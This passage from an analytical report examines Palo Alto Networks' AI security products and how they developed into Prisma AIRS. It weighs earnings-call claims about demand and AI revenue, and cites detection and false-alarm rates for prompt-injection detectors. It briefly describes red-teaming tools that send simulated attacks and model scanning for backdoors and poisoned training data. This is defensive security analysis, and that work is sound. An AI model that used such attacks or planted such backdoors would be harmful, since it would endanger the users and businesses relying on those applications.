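Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, compared the filters built into other companies' AI platforms and found that their effectiveness varied widely. Some often flagged harmless requests as threats, especially requests to review code. The launch posts and documentation for AI Runtime Security contain no equivalent figures for the company's own detector.

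A detection rate is hard to interpret without the matching false alarm rate. *PromptShield* (2025), a study of injection detectors, tested Meta's PromptGuard at several thresholds. At the standard threshold, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of injections and wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 1.0%, but detection fell to 12.8%.

These results do not apply to Palo Alto Networks' detector, which may be much better, but they show that even a low false alarm rate can interrupt many harmless transactions in a busy application. If nearly all of the 200,000 daily transactions in the earlier example were harmless, a detector with a false alarm rate of 2.9% would interrupt about 5,800 of them a day, and one with a rate of 1.0% would interrupt about 2,000.

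## Claimed customers and the move into Prisma AIRS

Palo Alto Networks' executives discussed demand for their AI security products on all five quarterly earnings calls from May 2024 to May 2025. In their prepared remarks, they gave customer counts for only one of the 2024 products, AI Access Security, which controls employees' use of outside AI tools. They described demand for AI Runtime Security and AI-SPM mostly in qualitative terms.

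The measures they used are easy to confuse. Interest may mean only that someone requested a demonstration. A pipeline is the estimated value of deals that sales staff are still trying to close. A signed contract is a sale, but the buyer may take months to start using the product, or may never use it.

### Demand, call by call

On 20 May 2024, less than two weeks after the announcement, Arora reported "strong early customer engagement" on Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024). He had just listed the three AI security products with several AI assistants and a bundle of firewall services, so the phrase covered all of them. None of the three products was on general sale yet, so for them "engagement" can only have meant meetings, demonstrations or early trials.

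In August, Palo Alto Networks reported interest in AI Access Security from more than 1,000 customers, following an early access programme in July. Arora said AI Runtime Security was "experiencing strong interest" from Prisma Cloud and network security customers, but gave no number. About AI-SPM, he said only that the company had released it. The 1,000 figure therefore covers only AI Access Security, not the whole portfolio, and measures interest rather than purchases.

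Arora also told analysts that the company's existing software firewall customers could add AI protection by turning on a switch, without deploying anything new. But the setup guides describe adding new firewalls, changing network routes and installing certificates, so interested customers would have needed some time to get AI Runtime Security working.

By November, hundreds of customers were using AI Access Security, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2024). Arora said that AI Runtime Security and AI-SPM had "seen positive early traction", but again gave no number. In February 2025, he said on Palo Alto Networks' *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that AI Access Security had passed 300 users.

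The figures for AI Access Security give a rough idea of how often customer interest led to use. Six months after more than 1,000 customers had shown interest, a little over 300 were using it, and some of those may not have been among the original 1,000, so at most about three in ten had become users. Arora had called it the product customers wanted most, and Palo Alto Networks could easily turn it on for companies that already used its remote access service. AI Runtime Security, which took more work to install, probably did no better.

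The best evidence that anyone paid for AI Runtime Security also comes from the February call. Arora said the API intercept had helped the company win its first seven-figure software firewall deal for AI. He also reported an eight-figure pipeline for AI firewalls. He did not name the buyer or say whether it had deployed anything.

The API intercept needs no firewall, so it is odd that it helped to sell firewalls. The licensing may explain this, since customers paid for both intercepts from the same pool of credits. If so, the buyer could have spent part of the money on ordinary firewalls, and the deal's value is an upper limit on what the buyer paid for AI protection.

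Arora said nothing specific about AI-SPM in his prepared remarks that day, but he praised DSPM, the data scanning module that AI-SPM depended on, for some of the strongest early adoption of any new cloud security feature. DSPM's adoption is weak evidence of demand for AI-SPM, because AI-SPM started automatically once a customer had set up DSPM. Some customers probably had it running without having chosen it.

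On 20 May 2025, three weeks after the launch of Prisma AIRS, Arora said the company was talking to hundreds of prospects about the product and already had an eight-figure pipeline for it, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He had described AI firewalls the same way in February. The two statements do not show whether demand had grown, because "eight-figure" covers anything from $10 million to just under $100 million and some of the deals may have been the same.

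Palo Alto Networks named no users of AI Runtime Security or AI-SPM in its launch posts, its press releases or its executives' prepared remarks on these calls. It did name customers for other products. In August 2024 Arora described a large deal with the oilfield services company Schlumberger that included Prisma Cloud, but did not mention AI-SPM as part of it.

The closest to a named customer is Glean, which makes AI search software for businesses. The May 2025 call opened with a video featuring Glean, but in his remarks Arora did not say which product it used, if any. That November he listed it among the companies whose platforms worked with Prisma AIRS, which makes it a partner but not necessarily a customer. Many companies prefer not to disclose which security products they use, so the lack of names does not mean there were no users. But there is no user's account to compare with Palo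 Alto Networks' own.

### What the AI revenue figure counted

On the August 2024 call, Palo Alto Networks also said its AI products had passed $200 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of current subscriptions. Arora gave the figure between remarks about the new security products, and a Morgan Stanley analyst took it for "AI security ARR".

Arora told the analyst that "not a lot" of the revenue came from the three new products. Part of the total came from XSIAM, a system that collects a company's security data and helps its staff detect and respond to attacks. Another sizeable part came from AIOps, software that predicts faults in Palo Alto Networks' firewalls and warns customers before they run out of capacity. Both products use AI for security work, but neither protects a customer's own AI applications.

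This was almost inevitable because the figure is for 31 July 2024, when the three products were just going on sale.

In May 2025 the chief financial officer, Dipak Golechha, put AI ARR at about $400 million, more than 2.5 times the figure a year earlier. This implies that Palo Alto Networks had less than $160 million of AI ARR at the end of April 2024, a week before it announced the three products. The measure predates those products, and they contributed nothing to the 2024 figure.

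XSIAM alone could explain most of the later growth. On the same call, Arora said XSIAM had about 270 customers, paying more than $1 million a year on average, or at least $270 million in total. XSIAM's ARR had also more than tripled in a year, so it had grown by roughly $180 million or more. If the company included all of XSIAM's ARR in the $400 million, XSIAM made up about two thirds of that total, leaving at most $130 million for AIOps and everything else the company classed as AI.

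This is an estimate, because the executives gave no breakdown. Sales of AI Runtime Security and AI-SPM may have made up some of the remainder, but their share cannot be calculated from the total. Even a breakdown might not have revealed that share, because Arora expected AI firewalls to increase sales of ordinary software firewalls and thought customers would stop distinguishing between AI traffic and other cloud traffic.

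### The launch of Prisma AIRS

Palo Alto Networks (2025) launched Prisma AIRS on 28 April 2025, describing it as a platform that built on the Secure AI by Design portfolio. The announcement lists five components but does not match them to the older products. The matches below are based on what each component does and, for runtime security, also on the documentation.

| Prisma AIRS component | Purpose | 2024 predecessor |
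|---|---|---|
| AI Model Scanning | Checks models for tampering and malicious code | None |
| Posture Management | Finds excessive permissions, exposed data and risky settings | AI-SPM, judging by function |
| AI Red Teaming | Simulates attacks on a customer's AI applications and models | None |
| Runtime Security | Protects running applications from prompt injection, data leaks and other threats | AI Runtime Security |
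| AI Agent Security | Protects agents from impersonation, altered memory and misuse of their tools | Mostly new, though the company had extended the API intercept to agents by January 2025 |

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to choose and carry out actions, such as changing a customer's order. An injected instruction is more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot that can only reply, because the agent may act on it.

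The runtime component also had a longer list of threats than its predecessor, with the addition of toxic content, malicious code, hallucination (a model's false statements) and requests that overload a system. None of these is among the three protections documented for the network intercept, so they should not count as features of the product launched in July 2024.

As in May 2024, some of what the company announced was still planned. Palo Alto Networks' *Deploy Bravely with Prisma AIRS* (2025), published the same day as the launch announcement, ends with a standard warning that some of the features it mentions might not yet be available. Agent security was apparently one of them. The launch announcement lists it as a capability, but three weeks later Arora told investors that Prisma AIRS "will add security for AI agents in the future".

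### AI Runtime Security under a new name

The move into Prisma AIRS was mostly a change of name for AI Runtime Security. The main page of Palo Alto Networks' current documentation, *Prisma AIRS*, still has "ai-runtime-security" in its web address. On that page, the network intercept is called AI Runtime Firewall and the API intercept is called AI Runtime API. Their descriptions are similar to the earlier ones, and the setup guide, the medical assistant example and the licence limit on daily transactions all carried over.

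Existing customers therefore probably kept their installed firewalls and code, and saw the new name mainly in the console and manuals. The company does not appear to have announced a compulsory migration. Model scanning and red teaming, however, were additional products, and nothing in the launch announcement suggests that a 2024 licence included them.

### AI-SPM and Cortex Cloud

AI-SPM has a more complicated history because its platform, Prisma Cloud, changed first. On 13 February 2025, ten weeks before the Prisma AIRS launch, the company introduced Cortex Cloud, which combined Prisma Cloud with tools for detecting attacks in progress and connected both to Cortex, the platform for security operations staff. Palo Alto Networks promised existing Prisma Cloud customers "a seamless upgrade" and said that DSPM would be part of the new product. Arora did not say in his prepared remarks what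 would happen to AI-SPM or to the risk rules customers had written for it.

Cortex Cloud does have a similar function, called AI Security. Palo Alto Networks' *Supported services in Cortex Cloud AI Security* lists six services:

- on AWS: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon SageMaker and Amazon S3 Vectors
- on Azure: Azure AI Foundry, Azure OpenAI and Azure AI Search

AI-SPM's original list also included Bedrock and Azure OpenAI, but not SageMaker. The later list has no Google service, although AI-SPM covered Google's Vertex endpoints from the start. A Prisma Cloud customer with models on Vertex had good reason to ask about this before upgrading.

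Cortex Cloud customers must enable DSPM to discover all AI assets on Azure, just as AI-SPM customers had to set it up first. This shared requirement suggests that the two products are related. Customers can now switch DSPM off for everything except AI services, which would suit a company that wants the AI inventory without scanning all its other data.

Prisma AIRS includes posture management too, so by mid-2025 the company had two possible successors to AI-SPM. The Prisma AIRS documentation page has a paragraph each on the firewall, the API, model security and red teaming, but mentions posture management only by name. The Cortex Cloud page doesn't mention Prisma AIRS.

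The two functions seem to have separate licences. Cortex Cloud AI Security requires one of three licences (Cloud Posture Security, Cloud Runtime Security or Cortex XSIAM Premium), none of which is a Prisma AIRS licence. It is unclear whether the two functions share code or an inventory of a customer's models. They could be two views of one scanner or two separate products, and a customer deciding which to buy would need to know.

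Cortex Cloud looks like the direct successor for customers who already had AI-SPM, because Palo Alto Networks told them to expect an upgrade to Cortex Cloud. The posture component of Prisma AIRS does a similar job, but AI-SPM may not have simply become part of Prisma AIRS. The company was still using the AI-SPM name in November 2025.

Arora's comments in May 2025 help explain why runtime protection came first in Prisma AIRS. He said the company had spent too long on posture in its cloud business, while rivals added similar tools and prices fell. In AI security, he said, the company was "aggressively starting with runtime security".

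### Protect AI and version 2.0

On the day it launched Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks announced that it would buy Protect AI, a Seattle startup. Early reports put the price above $500 million. The company later reported the price as $700 million in cash and replacement share awards.

Protect AI's Recon tool tested applications before deployment with a library of 450 simulated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks buys Protect AI for reported $500M+* (2025). Its Layer tool filtered malicious prompts after deployment. Layer overlapped with AI Runtime Security, but Recon did work that neither of Palo Alto Networks' 2024 products did. AI Runtime Security acts on attacks that arrive in the traffic, while a red teaming tool sends attacks itself and examines the responses. The owner of a support chatbot could therefore learn before launch that it reveals other people's orders.

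Model scanning added a check that posture and runtime tools lacked by examining a model file before a program loads it. Developers often download models that others have trained, and some file formats can contain code that runs as soon as the model is loaded. A posture tool could report that the file exists and who can open it. A runtime tool would detect nothing until the application began exchanging messages, and the code might already have run by then.

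In May 2025 Arora said that customers had been asking for model scanning and red teaming, and that the company looked for an acquisition because it expected to need six months to build them itself. This is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, which listed both as capabilities of Prisma AIRS before the purchase of Protect AI was complete. The company may have had early versions of its own or been counting on Protect AI's. Arora also said that Protect AI's team would run the AI security business, which suggests that the company was buying more than the two features.

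The purchase was complete by 18 August 2025, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). On 28 October Palo Alto Networks (2025) released Prisma AIRS 2.0, which it said completed the "native integration" of Protect AI. The release had three main parts:

- **AI Red Teaming** used more than 500 specialised attacks and could run continuously. The number is close to the 450 in Recon's library, although the company did not say that one grew out of the other.
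- **AI Model Security** examined a model's internal structure for hidden backdoors, poisoned data and malicious code. It also listed the model's training datasets, licences and software dependencies.
- **AI Agent Security** made an inventory of a customer's agents, including unapproved ones, and inspected their activity as they worked.

The claim about poisoned data is more plausible than the 2024 claims because AI Model Security at least examined the model, which is what poisoning damages. However, the announcement included no test results, and backdoors in trained models are difficult to find. A few false refund tickets in the support chatbot's training data might leave no recognisable trace in the model's structure.

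### Adoption of Prisma AIRS

The evidence of sales became stronger after the launch. In August 2025 Palo Alto Networks reported an eight-figure Prisma AIRS deal (at least $10 million) with a global professional services company it did not name. The AI firewall deal reported in February was worth at least $1 million. In November Arora said on Palo Alto Networks' *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the number of Prisma AIRS deals had more than doubled from the previous quarter, but he did not give the number for either quarter.

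He also said on that call that the company had more than 12,500 software firewall customers. That number covers the whole software firewall business, so it doesn't show how many of those customers had bought AI protection.

None of this shows how much demand there was for the 2024 products. The doubling took place between August and October 2025, the first quarter in which Palo Alto Networks owned Protect AI for all or nearly all of the period. A deal in that quarter might have been for red teaming or model scanning alone, which Palo Alto Networks did not sell in 2024, might have come from a customer Protect AI was already pursuing, or might have been a renewal of AI Runtime Security under its new name. Customer totals from 2026 would be an even poorer guide because the company kept adding to the platform, with updates listed in its documentation as late as July 2026. Estimating demand for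 the original products from such a total would require knowing which components each customer bought and when, and, for AI-SPM, the figures for Cortex Cloud as well.
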